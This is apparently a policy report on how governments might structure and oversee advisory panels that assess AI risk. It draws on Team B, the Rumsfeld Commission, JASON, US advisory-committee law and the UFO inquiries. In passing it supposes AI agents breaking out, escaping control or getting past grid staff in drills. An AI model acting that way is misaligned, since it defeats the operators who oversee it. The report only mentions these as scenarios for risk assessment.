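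There were three B Teams. Two studied technical questions, Soviet air defences and the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the third studied Soviet objectives. "Team B" usually means the third. Its leader was Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, and its members included William Van Cleave, a professor, and General Daniel Graham, according to *Recommendations of Team 'B'*. Paul Nitze, Seymour Weiss and Paul Wolfowitz were advisers. The board helped to choose the members, who could see all the data that the government's own analysts had. They worked fast. The CIA's record of the *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) covers a session on 18 August, and the final report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), dates from December.

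Team B's main complaint was that government analysts looked at Soviet weapons programmes one at a time and assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. Under American doctrine, neither side could win a nuclear war, because each could destroy the other after being attacked. Team B argued that the Soviet leadership had never accepted this and was building forces to fight, survive and win such a war. Team B and the government analysts had the same photographs and missile counts, so they disagreed far more about Soviet intent than about capability.

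The two sides wrote their drafts separately and then met formally three times. The Senate committee found that the technical teams and the agencies' analysts learned from each other. The session on objectives went worse, partly because the agencies sent fairly junior specialists to debate well-known and articulate opponents. Details then leaked to the press in what the committee called a "garbled and one-sided form". A newspaper reported that Team B had completely reversed the official estimate, which the committee said was incorrect.

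The senators agreed that outside review was legitimate but disagreed about almost everything else. The committee concluded that the choice of members had predetermined the panel's findings on Soviet objectives. Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that the panel was meant to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to choose people who had disagreed with them. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had refused to say which side was right about the Soviet Union, and that nobody can judge an estimate without asking whether it is accurate. He also complained that for years the estimates had confined dissent to "little footnotes".

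Later evidence mostly went against Team B, though Wallop had a point about accuracy. Team B had expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had about 235. When Team B found no sign that the Soviet navy had a new way of detecting submarines that didn't rely on sound, it suggested that the navy might have deployed one anyway, and by that reasoning no search could ever be reassuring. A CIA review in 1989 found that the official estimates from 1974 to 1986 had themselves overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces, so Team B was pushing up estimates that were already too high.

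Its criticism of how the agencies worked has held up better. In the 1960s, the agencies did underestimate the number of Soviet missiles. A review in the CIA's files, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, faults the team for thin documentation and calls its charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic". But the reviewer thought the central complaint was largely right, because the agencies put too little effort into understanding what motivated Soviet military policy. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints parts of the report, argues that American analysts still make some of the same errors about adversaries.

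### The Rumsfeld Commission

In November 1995 the intelligence agencies estimated that no country beyond the declared nuclear powers would acquire a ballistic missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states or Canada within 15 years. Many in Congress who wanted a national missile defence thought this complacent. An outside panel under Robert Gates, a former CIA director, largely upheld the agencies' judgement. Congress then created another panel, and the Republican majority secured six of its nine seats (Thielmann, 2003, *Rumsfeld Reprise?*).

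The Republican leaders' nominees included Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary who chaired the commission, and Wolfowitz, who had advised Team B. The Democratic leaders nominated General Lee Butler, the defence analyst Barry Blechman and the physicist Richard Garwin. Garwin opposed the missile defence system that the commission's supporters hoped to justify, so the commissioners had less in common than Team B's members.

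The commission first met on 14 January 1998 and delivered a 307-page classified report on 15 July. Its members had access to documents and hundreds of briefings from across the intelligence agencies. *What we did* (Garwin, 1998) describes a method close to hypothesis testing. The commissioners asked what a country would need in order to build a long-range missile in the 1990s, then looked for facts for or against the idea that a given country was doing so. Rumsfeld had every commissioner agree to every word. Members could add dissenting footnotes, preferably backed by at least two commissioners, but nobody did.

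The Rumsfeld Commission unanimously concluded in its *Report of the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat* (1998) that North Korea and Iran could inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten. The United States might not know about the decision for several of those years. The commissioners thought intelligence agencies had relied too much on the American and Soviet experience of building missiles. A newer missile power could buy foreign help, hide its work and accept a missile that was inaccurate and unsafe by American standards.

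George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, defended his agency's longer timeline in a letter to members of Congress on the day the report came out, according to the Arms Control Association. Garwin considered the differences "more apparent than real". He argued that the agencies had predicted what other countries would do, while the commission described what those countries could do if they gave missiles a high priority, funded them fully and used foreign help well.

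Few readers remembered that distinction. On 31 August North Korea launched a three-stage rocket, which failed to put its small satellite into orbit but seemed to confirm the warning. According to Thielmann, the agencies' next full estimate, in 1999, emphasized what "could" happen over what was likely. It also counted a missile as a threat from its first flight test, whereas the earlier standard had required the missile to be ready for use. The new standard made the projected date of the threat earlier, even though the missiles themselves had not changed.

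After five years, none of the countries had tested a missile with even half the range of an intercontinental one, and Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official, called the commission's forecast "spectacularly wrong". He was not a neutral critic, because his old bureau had been the only agency to dissent in public. But later events also gave the forecast little support. North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile in July 2017, 19 years after the report. Iran had not tested one by then, and the American-led invasion of 2003 had removed the Iraqi government. During the 15 years covered by the agencies' 1995 estimate, no new country successfully tested a missile that could reach the 48 contiguous states.

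None of this strictly refutes the commission, because "within about five years of a decision" can be shown wrong only if somebody knows when the decision was made, and the commissioners said that the United States might not know. The wording also helps explain how nine people who disagreed about missile defence could all sign. A panel on AI could easily make the same kind of forecast by reporting that a rival "could" use a stolen model to black out a city within a year of deciding to. The minister would still need to know how likely the rival was to make that decision, and which observations would show that the panel had been mistaken.

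### Does a competing team correct bias?

A panel's verdict is weaker evidence than it seems if the people who chose its members knew what they wanted to hear. Bayes' rule shows how much weaker. Suppose a president thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the official estimate is too low, and appoints a panel to check. If the panel would report "too low" 80 per cent of the time when the estimate was too low and 20 per cent of the time when it wasn't, that report should raise the president's figure to 63 per cent. But if the members are so committed to that answer that they would give it 95 per cent of the time when it was true and 85 per cent of the time when it wasn't, the same report should raise the figure only to 32 per cent.

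Asking repeatedly also influences the verdict. When Congress disliked one panel's answer and appointed another, the second answer resulted partly from its decision to ask again.

Moynihan's defence still has some merit, because a biased team can produce a good argument, and others can check it regardless of who made it. The technical B Teams probably did better than the one on Soviet objectives because their arguments were easier to check. Air defences and missile accuracy leave physical evidence, so analysts could compare calculations and change their minds. Evidence about what Soviet leaders wanted fitted either side's view, and prestige had more influence.

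If a government appointed only loss-of-control researchers or only sceptics to assess AI, it could guess their verdict before they met. It would learn more by appointing a team of each, matched in seniority, and giving each team a narrow claim to attack. In the blackout example, one team would try to show that an agent could get past the grid's staff, and the other that the staff would stop it. Both would receive the same drill results. Someone from neither team would then have to record which arguments held up, because a minister who receives two opposed reports can choose the more convenient one.

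### How experts have done on AI

In January 2017 the JASON scientists completed a study for the Pentagon in which they distinguished sharply between AI and artificial general intelligence. Deep learning, in which a program learns from large amounts of data, was advancing quickly. Research on general intelligence was a small part of the field and, in their view, got more attention than its results justified. They wrote that to most computer scientists the claimed existential threats from AI seemed "at best uninformed". They also warned that deep learning systems were hard to make reliable, to verify and to protect from attack, and urged the Pentagon to support research on those problems.

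Five months later, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and companies now pursue general intelligence through deep learning. Much of the study's reassurance depended on a distinction between the two subjects that has mostly disappeared. Its warning about reliability has held up far better, as the agent breakouts of 2026 showed. The study fairly described what most researchers were working on at the time, but current work is weak evidence of what will be possible ten years later. An official who relied on the study would have needed a list of results that should reopen the question, and the transformer's success at one language task after another would have been a good candidate.

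The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict, can measure errors more precisely because its participants give probabilities. In 2022 it ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people who had predicted well on other topics. One question was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters put the chance at 2.3 per cent and the experts at 8.6 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

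A single miss proves little, since events with a 2 per cent chance sometimes happen, but both groups also gave low probabilities to the scores that models later reached on several other tests. In 2026 the institute's researchers reported that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A panel should therefore suspect that its own members' dates for new AI capabilities are too late. The experts came closer than the superforecasters on these questions, which is some reason to have specialists on the panel.

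### Capability is not harm

A panel would be wrong to correct forecasts of harm by the same amount. For a model to cause a catastrophe, it has to be capable enough, somebody has to misuse it or lose control of it, and the defences have to fail. The expertise of people who build models is mostly in the first of these. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 2 per cent. The institute later scored the short-term questions and found that the more accurate participants were not consistently on either side of that disagreement.

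A forecast about a mathematics contest can be checked within a few years, but waiting won't quickly settle a disagreement about the chance of an AI catastrophe. If the true chance is 1 per cent a year, five years will pass without one about 95 per cent of the time; if it is 0.1 per cent, the figure is 99.5 per cent. Five years without a catastrophe are therefore only about 1.05 times as likely at the lower risk, which should hardly change anyone's mind.

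A panel can get around part of this by asking for conditional forecasts. In a study the institute published in 2025, the median biology and biosecurity expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent a year. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if an AI could match a team of expert virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts didn't expect an AI to do this before 2030, but one had already done it by the time the study came out.

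The experts were wrong about the date by at least five years. It is still unknown whether they were right that the risk would rise fivefold, because a written test can't show that a novice could do the lab work. But a panel that had both figures could have raised its estimate from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent as soon as the result arrived, and spent its next meeting on whether the written test was the right trigger.

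## Legal and practical ways to work out of public view

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) largely determines whether outsiders can attend a panel's meeting, or even learn that it took place. Congress passed the Act because agencies were taking advice from many informal panels, some dominated by the industries concerned, and the public often couldn't tell who had given what advice. The Act still allows a lot of secrecy, but officials who want it have to fit their group into one of a few legal categories.

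### What the Act requires

Marchsteiner explains in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, an overview for Congress, that the law generally covers any group that the president or an agency sets up or uses to get advice, if at least one member comes from outside the federal government. Calling the group a task force or a working group makes no difference.

Before a covered group can meet, the government must file a charter stating the group's purpose, duties, expected cost and duration, and the official it reports to. Its members must represent a fair balance of viewpoints. The government normally announces each meeting at least 15 days ahead in the Federal Register, its official journal. Anyone can attend and read the minutes, drafts and working papers, except for material protected by freedom-of-information law. A federal official must be present and can end the meeting.

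An agency that creates a new group on its own initiative must normally also give 15 days' notice before filing the charter. If the two notice periods run one after the other, they use up a month of a four-month inquiry, so even officials with nothing to hide may look for a way around the Act.

### The lawful exceptions

The simplest exception is for groups made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees, such as the Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The committee must meet quarterly, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), but it doesn't have to open its meetings to the public.

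A federal appeals court widened this exception in 2005, in a case about the energy policy group that Vice President Dick Cheney had led. Critics said industry lobbyists had taken part so fully that they were effectively members. The court held that an outsider counts as a member only if he has a vote, or a veto where the group works by consensus. An official group can therefore invite a chief executive to every session and adopt everything he suggests, and still legally consist wholly of officials.

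The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) doesn't apply to committees that the CIA or the Federal Reserve sets up or uses. Under the current text published by GovInfo, committees of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence are exempt only if the Director determines that they can't comply for reasons of national security. A separate law requires the Director to notify the congressional intelligence committees when creating an advisory committee, and to tell them who is on it and why it can't comply with FACA.

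A group that FACA does cover can still close a meeting to the public, but only for the part that needs to be closed. The president or the head of the agency must state the legal ground in writing. Two of the grounds are classified information and trade secrets, which together would cover most of what a company could tell a panel about an unreleased model. The group must still keep minutes and publish a summary of its closed work at least once a year.

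Subcommittees can usually meet in private if they report to a parent committee instead of directly to the government. The parent committee has to deliberate on their work. If it simply passes a draft along, the subcommittee is in effect advising the government itself, and the open-meeting rules apply to it.

ACUS's *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a page in a sourcebook for federal agencies, lists committees of the National Academy of Sciences among those outside the Act. Congress added separate requirements for the National Academies in 1997. An academy must publish the names of the people it plans to appoint and invite comments, hold its evidence sessions in public, and publish the final report, though it can withhold classified material. The members deliberate in private. If an academy breaks these rules, the agency that asked for the advice can't use it.

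The panel of twelve proposed earlier would have outsiders with votes, so FACA would cover it by default. The government would have these options:

| Route | What the government would have to do | What the public could still see |
|---|---|---|
| FACA charter with closed sessions | Give written reasons for each closure | The charter, members, meeting dates and a yearly summary |
| Officials only | Take away the outsiders' votes | Whatever the officials choose to publish |
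| Intelligence exemption | Have the Director of National Intelligence set up the panel and make the formal determination | Possibly nothing |
| Subcommittee | Find a parent committee willing to debate the draft | The parent's debate, unless it is closed too |
| National Academies | Let an academy choose the members and run the study | Proposed members, evidence sessions and the final report |

The charter with closed sessions suits this panel best. It takes somewhat longer, but it protects the secrets that matter and keeps the members' names public, so outsiders can at least judge whether the panel is lopsided. An officials-only panel would be quicker, but the sceptical researcher and the civil liberties lawyer would lose their votes, and an official could leave their objections out of the report.

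### The Super Intelligence Force

Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the venture capitalist David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as "external participants" in the Force, alongside officials. Under the Cheney ruling, the main question is whether the two external participants have a vote or a veto, but no published account of the Force specifies this.

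Only Clayton can exempt a committee of the national intelligence office, but there is no report that he has done so. It isn't clear that he could exempt the Force, since the president set it up and the exemption covers committees that Clayton's office establishes or uses.

Nobody seems to have publicly raised the FACA question about the Force. The Democrats quoted in Hindustan Times had other complaints. Representative Lori Trahan said the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or just good publicity.

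The public knows the Force's charter only through press accounts, which are hard to reconcile. According to the Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Hindustan Times, the charter limits the Force to existing powers. According to another account, the charter directs the Force to examine whether AI companies should be legally required to report breaches, a requirement that would probably need a new law. Publishing the charter would show whether the Force is limited to existing powers.

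The risk study may be the most open part of the work. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports Clayton saying that Sacks would lead it. Sacks co-chairs PCAST, the council that the Force asked for the study. A White House *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes PCAST as having up to 24 members from industry, academia and government. Past versions of the council have worked under FACA. If this one does too, a small group can draft the study in private, but the full council would have to discuss it at a meeting announced in advance, and could close only the parts it had legal grounds to close. PCAST has not been especially forthcoming, however. NTD's *Trump Appoints Major Tech Leaders to White House Council* mentions a letter in which two dozen House Democrats criticised a lack of transparency and asked for a formal report on the council's plans.

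Sacks' two roles also weaken the formal separation between the risk study and the Force's recommendations.

### A lawsuit over a similar group

A pending lawsuit may show how much the Act still restrains groups like these. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future battlefields and the technologies that American forces will need on them. He put Emil Michael, one of the Force's vice chairs, in charge. MeriTalk's *Watchdogs Sue Pentagon to Halt Project Meridian Until Legal Compliance* names Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey of the defence company Anduril, and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich as co-directors from outside government.

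The watchdog groups Project On Government Oversight, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, and Public Citizen sued on 2 November. Their *Complaint* (2026) calls Meridian a "prototypical advisory committee" that had already met at least twice. The plaintiffs allege that the Pentagon filed no charter, published no notices, opened no meetings to the public and chose an unbalanced membership. They want the court to stop the project and bar the Pentagon from acting on its recommendations until the project complies.

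The Pentagon told MeriTalk that it doesn't comment on litigation. It may argue that Meridian is a contractor's project, since MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, leads the work. In *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (Federal News Network, 2026), Scott Amey of the Project On Government Oversight said that the department was trying to present Meridian as "some kind of contractor-like service", and that this didn't match the memo.

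That defence has a precedent. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that FACA did not cover a panel that a contractor had assembled to review a benzene report for the Environmental Protection Agency, because the agency had neither established nor controlled the panel. The Pentagon would find this harder to argue about Meridian, since Hegseth commissioned the project himself, named its co-directors and put his own under secretary in charge. But MITRE has announced that the outside experts will "inform the development of strategic recommendations", which would help the Pentagon argue that they advise MITRE rather than the Pentagon itself.

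The plaintiffs also have little time. Meridian's report is due on 28 January 2027, 87 days after they sued, and a court can easily take longer. In 2020 a judge ruled that a presidential commission on policing had broken FACA, partly because all its members came from law enforcement. The commission still published its report, with a court-ordered disclaimer about the violation. Nobody has filed a similar case against the Force, whose 120 days end on 12 February, so anyone who did would have even less time.

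### JASON

JASON has done secret work for the government through a contractor for more than sixty years. A group of young university physicists founded it in 1960 with money from the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA. They wanted a new generation of scientists to follow the Manhattan Project veterans as defence advisers without having to give up their university posts.

Existing members choose new ones. They gather for about six weeks each summer, usually in La Jolla, California. Agencies bring questions and brief the members, often with classified material, and small teams write reports in response. The agency that paid for a study decides who can read it, subject to laws on secrecy and public records.

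The Pentagon hires a contractor to run JASON. HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete* reproduces a May 2026 Pentagon notice that describes the arrangement. JASON has about 70 members. The contractor arranges at least four meetings a year, handles travel and money, provides secure rooms and computers, and manages the members' security. The Pentagon buys these services without appointing anyone to the group, so JASON fits the 1999 ruling much better than Project Meridian does.

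JASON has stayed fairly independent by choosing its own members. When DARPA tried to get a say over new members in 2002, JASON refused, at the risk of closing. According to Physics World, the dispute ended with a new arrangement in which MITRE managed the group and answered directly to the Pentagon's head of research. But members tend to pick people like themselves, and nobody outside can insist on balance. JASON's independence from its sponsor also didn't help it foresee what deep learning would do after its 2017 study of AI.

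JASON is vulnerable because it depends on a contract, and the Pentagon can stop paying for it without dismissing anyone, as it did in 2019. The cancellation became public only because Representative Jim Cooper asked about it at a hearing, as Aftergood recounts in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (2019). The nuclear weapons agency offered an eight-month contract to keep the group going, and Congress ordered the Pentagon to make a new arrangement. The Pentagon requested no money for JASON in the following budget, so the House added $3 million, according to FAS, a scientists' organisation in Washington. Congress had by then told the Pentagon to consult the group on subjects including "existential and technologically-amplified threats to national security", which plainly fits AI.

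JASON was still working in March 2026, when it finished a study, required by Congress, of how the plutonium in American warheads ages. The unclassified summary of JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) is marked for the nuclear weapons agency and its contractors only, but it is on a watchdog group's website. One detail is blacked out and labeled with a code from freedom-of-information law, so the copy probably came from a records request.

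MITRE's contract was due to expire on 27 August 2026. The May notice sought an organisation to take over or continue the work, which suggests that the Pentagon meant to keep JASON. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has signed a new contract.

### Britain

Britain has no equivalent of FACA, so a minister can set up an advisory group without a charter, public notice or open meetings. A government code of practice encourages scientific advisory committees to publish their membership and minutes, but it is guidance, and a court wouldn't halt a group for ignoring it.

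Anyone can request a group's papers under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, but the Act has an absolute exemption for information that comes from the intelligence agencies or relates to them. A board that includes the head of GCHQ, like the one that advised the Frontier AI Taskforce, could therefore lawfully withhold many of its papers.

The main outside check is Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose nine members can see secret material and report to Parliament. The prime minister can require the committee to leave out of its reports anything that would damage the agencies' work.

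### Four degrees of discretion

After choosing the group's legal form, a government has to decide how much to reveal about it, and when. The most secret option is not to announce the group at all. Journalists and courts can't do much about a group they have never heard of, so only insiders can check it. In the United States, those insiders are mainly the congressional intelligence committees and the inspectors general, who each investigate one agency from within and have a legal right to its records.

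Oversight by the congressional intelligence committees and by inspectors general has gaps. The president must keep the committees informed of intelligence activities, but a study of American companies' models may not count as one. The Director of National Intelligence can block an inspector general's inquiry to protect vital national security interests, but must then give the committees the reasons. The White House has no inspector general, so a secret group of its staff might avoid that kind of review completely.

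An announced group that meets in private, such as the Super Intelligence Force, is easier to watch than a secret one. People know who leads the Force and when it should finish, so reporters can question its members, Congress can call them to testify, and somebody could sue under FACA. Freedom-of-information law doesn't reach the president's closest advisers, but it covers the Pentagon and the Federal Trade Commission, so people may be able to get some of the Force's papers from them. The Force's four leaders come from four agencies, each with its own inspector general, and none of those inspectors general can examine the whole group. Outsiders also can't check the Force's reasoning until there is a report to read, and they may not be able to check it even then.

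With delayed release, the group gives its full report to the government and the public gets it later. Until then, only cleared overseers can check it. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, an official who classifies a document must set a date or event for its release, normally within ten years but up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough. Ten years is too long for AI, because by then the models would be obsolete and the officials would have left, so it works better to tie release to an event. If a panel finds that a model can take over a certain make of water valve, for example, the report could come out once utilities have installed a fix. Some findings, such as a method for making a pathogen more contagious, may never be safe to release.

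A public report with a classified annex is the most open of the four options, at least while the decision is still being made. Outside experts can test the published argument immediately, and cleared readers in Congress can compare it with the annex. Over decades, the delayed report may be more open, because the annex can stay classified after people have forgotten it.

President Biden's AI directive of October 2024, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), had a long public text and an annex on sensitive matters, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. It was a set of orders to agencies, not an advisory report. President Trump rescinded and replaced the memorandum and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026. The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026),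 called for a new classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September. It isn't publicly clear whether officials met that date.

The 2024 text at least named one subject of its annex. The 2026 text mentions only "sensitive national security issues", so a reader can't tell whether the new annex deals with foreign armies, American companies or models that escape control. A panel could list the annex's subjects in the public report at almost no risk. It could also ask one cleared legislator from each party to read both the report and the secret annex, and say publicly whether the annex contradicts the published findings.

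## What secrecy and publicity have done to past assessments

Officials who keep a threat assessment private usually hope to protect dangerous details, avoid alarming people, keep rivals from reacting and let the advisory group's members speak freely. Secrecy has sometimes achieved these aims. It has also hidden mistakes, and in at least one case it gave the public a lasting reason to disbelieve a finding that was probably correct.

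### The argument for discretion

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that could cause harm or help somebody cause it, such as a recipe for a poison. He includes bare ideas, since a person who learns that an attack is possible may work out the details alone. He also includes drawing attention to known facts, since people can know a fact without noticing that it matters. This last hazard is especially awkward for a panel, because a government that singles out one danger from fifty shows attackers where to start, even if every fact in its report was already public.

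The best historical support for secrecy comes from nuclear physics. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for building a reactor, and his colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. In Germany Walther Bothe made a similar measurement, probably on impure graphite, and found that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's result mattered, because some German scientists suspected the impurities and the army may have rejected pure graphite because of its cost, but publication would have given Germany the correct measurement.

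A public finding can also start a race. Suppose a rival government will fund a programme if the expected benefit exceeds the cost, and a decisive technology would be worth ten times the cost. The government will then fund the programme once it thinks the technology has more than a 10 per cent chance of proving decisive. If a respected panel raises the government's estimate from 5 to 20 per cent, the government will start the programme, even if the panel recommended caution.

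Silence can also alert a rival. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. AI researchers publish constantly and thousands of people follow their work, so a sudden silence on one subject would be at least as noticeable.

During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles of the plant to leave. The advice covered perhaps 3,500 people, but about 144,000 left. Residents had spent two days hearing the company and the regulators contradict each other, and many told researchers that the confusing information was one reason they left. Supporters of discretion could cite the evacuation as evidence that publicity causes alarm, but it is at least as good an argument for giving people one clear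 account.

There is better evidence that experts speak more freely in private. In 1993, members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee (FOMC) learned that staff had kept verbatim records of their meetings, and the Fed agreed to publish them after five years. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, 2008) found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, 2018) also found that newer members conformed more, but that they came better prepared, and it judged the overall effect to be positive. The pressure to conform would probably be worse on an AI panel, where a member's next job or grant may depend on which side they seem to take in a public dispute.

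### The argument against it

Secrecy reduces the number of people who can find a mistake. If each careful reader has a 2 per cent chance of spotting a particular error, a panel of twelve will miss it about 78 per cent of the time (0.98¹²), while two hundred outside readers have less than a 2 per cent chance of missing it. This calculation assumes that readers miss errors independently. In practice, people with the same training overlook the same things, which strengthens the case for outsiders because a small panel is more likely to share a blind spot.

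Secrecy also helps interested parties, because a company that briefs a closed panel doesn't have to worry that a competitor or critic will contradict it. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had defended Team B in the Senate, later chaired a commission on government secrecy, whose 1997 report described secrecy as a form of regulation. It controls what citizens may know rather than what they may do, and they usually can't see how far it extends, whereas they can read ordinary regulations. Moynihan added that agencies treat secrets as assets and withhold them from each other, so the official who most needs a fact may never hear it.

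Secrecy can delay a warning. In August 2001 the FBI detained Zacarias Moussaoui, an al-Qaeda recruit who had been taking flying lessons in Minnesota, and did not publicise the arrest. The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that publicity about the arrest and a possible hijacking might have derailed the plot. The Commission had the benefit of hindsight, and investigators normally have good reasons to keep an arrest quiet. Still, the officials who withheld the news couldn't have known who would have recognised its importance.

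Political scientists have a more general objection. In *Security*, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde (1998) define "securitisation" as a process in which a leader presents an issue as a threat to survival, an audience accepts this, and the leader can then break rules that would normally apply. Secrecy is one of the measures this allows. Buzan and his colleagues generally consider securitisation a failure of ordinary politics, because it cuts short the debate over what to do. But their theory describes how a subject becomes a security matter, and deliberately leaves aside whether the danger is real. Sometimes it is, and a government that treated the uranium bomb as a security matter in 1940 was right to do so.

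Khlaaf and Myers West make a related complaint, that AI companies and safety organisations have used talk of an arms race with China and of speculative existential risks to settle how much danger is acceptable. They draw on the engineer Chauncey Starr's distinction between two scales for measuring harm to society. On one scale, each further day of disability counts for more than the last, so one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each. If the harm rises with the square of the days, for instance, the one person counts for 365² = 133,225 units and the 365 people together for 365. On the other scale, harm is proportional to the number of days, so the two cases are equal. Starr thought that autocracies and armies lean towards the proportional scale, while democracies mix the two.

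No experiment can settle which scale is right, so a closed panel that reports "acceptable risk" has made a political choice where nobody can object to it. This is a strong argument for publishing the threshold, but a much weaker one for publishing the evidence. It also doesn't support Khlaaf and Myers West's dismissal of existential risk, since the public might decide after an open debate to take that risk seriously.

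### The Robertson Panel

On two weekends in July 1952, radar operators at National Airport tracked unidentified objects over Washington, and the Air Force sent jets to look for them. Reports of flying saucers poured in from across the country. CIA officials worried mainly that Soviet bombers might arrive while a wave of sightings was tying up the air-defence network. They convened a panel of scientists to assess whether unidentified flying objects threatened the United States.

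H. P. Robertson, a physicist at Caltech, chaired the panel. The other members were the physicists Luis Alvarez and Samuel Goudsmit, the astronomer Thornton Page, and Lloyd Berkner, a specialist in radio and the upper atmosphere. Goudsmit had experience with exaggerated threats, having been scientific head of the wartime mission that found that Germany was far from building an atomic bomb. The panel met for about twelve hours between 14 and 17 January 1953, and Berkner missed the first two days.

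The Air Force had roughly 2,300 reports on file. The panel discussed eight in some detail and about fifteen more briefly, and watched two films. Navy analysts had spent around a thousand hours on one of the films, shot near Tremonton, Utah, and had ruled out birds and aircraft, but the panel thought the objects were probably gulls.

Air Force staff had favoured well-documented cases, so the 23 cases were not a random sample. That made the panel more likely to find a real threat if there was one, but readers outside the government couldn't check how the staff had chosen. If the sample had been random and none of the 23 cases showed a threat, as many as 12 per cent of the remaining reports could still have shown one (the 95 per cent upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/23)).

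The panel unanimously found no evidence of a direct threat to national security. It considered the reports themselves an indirect threat because they could clog communications, lead operators to ignore real warnings, and leave the public open to hostile propaganda that encouraged distrust of the authorities. The members therefore advised the government to strip the subject of its "aura of mystery". They proposed a campaign of training and "debunking" through television, films and articles, and mentioned Walt Disney's company as a possible producer. They also advised officials to watch civilian saucer clubs because of their influence on mass opinion and possible use for subversion.

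The verdict has held up. In 2024 a Pentagon office reviewed the government's investigations since 1945 and found no evidence that any sighting was extraterrestrial technology. The Air Force released a version of the findings in 1958 that left out the CIA's role, but the secrecy did not last. James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist who thought the sightings deserved serious study, saw the full report at an air base in 1966. When he went back for a copy, the CIA refused. A magazine published the story that September. Nearly the whole text came out in the 1970s, and readers who had suspected a cover-up could see its secret recommendation to reduce public interest in the sightings and monitor private clubs.

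Gerald Haines, a government historian writing in the CIA's journal in 1997, concluded that hiding the agency's role had fed later charges of conspiracy. He also wrote that in the 1950s and 1960s the Air Force gave false explanations for UFO sightings that were actually of secret American spy planes. Critics dispute his estimate that those planes caused more than half of all UFO reports, but the admission that the Air Force had misled people showed that public suspicion was partly justified.

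Page wrote in a 1992 letter that Robertson told the members in their first private session that their job was to reduce public concern. One man's memory after almost forty years is weak evidence. If it is accurate, the panel's instructions included part of its conclusion, which is the kind of defect a published mandate would have exposed.

### The Condon study

By 1966 the Air Force wanted an independent, public assessment of UFO reports. It paid the University of Colorado more than $500,000 for a study led by Edward Condon, a well-known physicist who had been a target of anti-communist investigations. His staff interviewed witnesses, analysed photographs and investigated new sightings in the field. After two years Condon concluded that 21 years of UFO reports had added nothing to scientific knowledge and that further extensive study was probably not worthwhile. The National Academy of Sciences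 reviewed and endorsed the report, and the Air Force released it in January 1969. By the end of that year the Air Force had closed its UFO programme.

Publicity didn't prevent a scandal. Before the study began, its coordinator, Robert Low, wrote in a memo that "the trick" would be to make the project look totally objective to the public while showing scientists that its staff expected to find nothing. Two staff members passed the memo on, Condon dismissed them in February 1968, and *Look* magazine reported the affair in May. The public therefore learned of the apparent bias while the study was still running, whereas McDonald didn't find the Robertson Panel's full report for 13 years.

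Critics could also use the study's own evidence against it. In 1970 a committee of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics noted that about 30 per cent of the cases remained unexplained and said that a reader could reach the opposite conclusion to Condon's. Unexplained cases aren't evidence of spacecraft, and the committee didn't claim they were. Its members could argue about the cases themselves, whereas critics of the Robertson Panel mostly had to argue about motives. Believers ended up distrusting both inquiries, but scientists willing to read a thousand pages could see the basis for Condon's conclusion.

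### Bird flu and the biosecurity board

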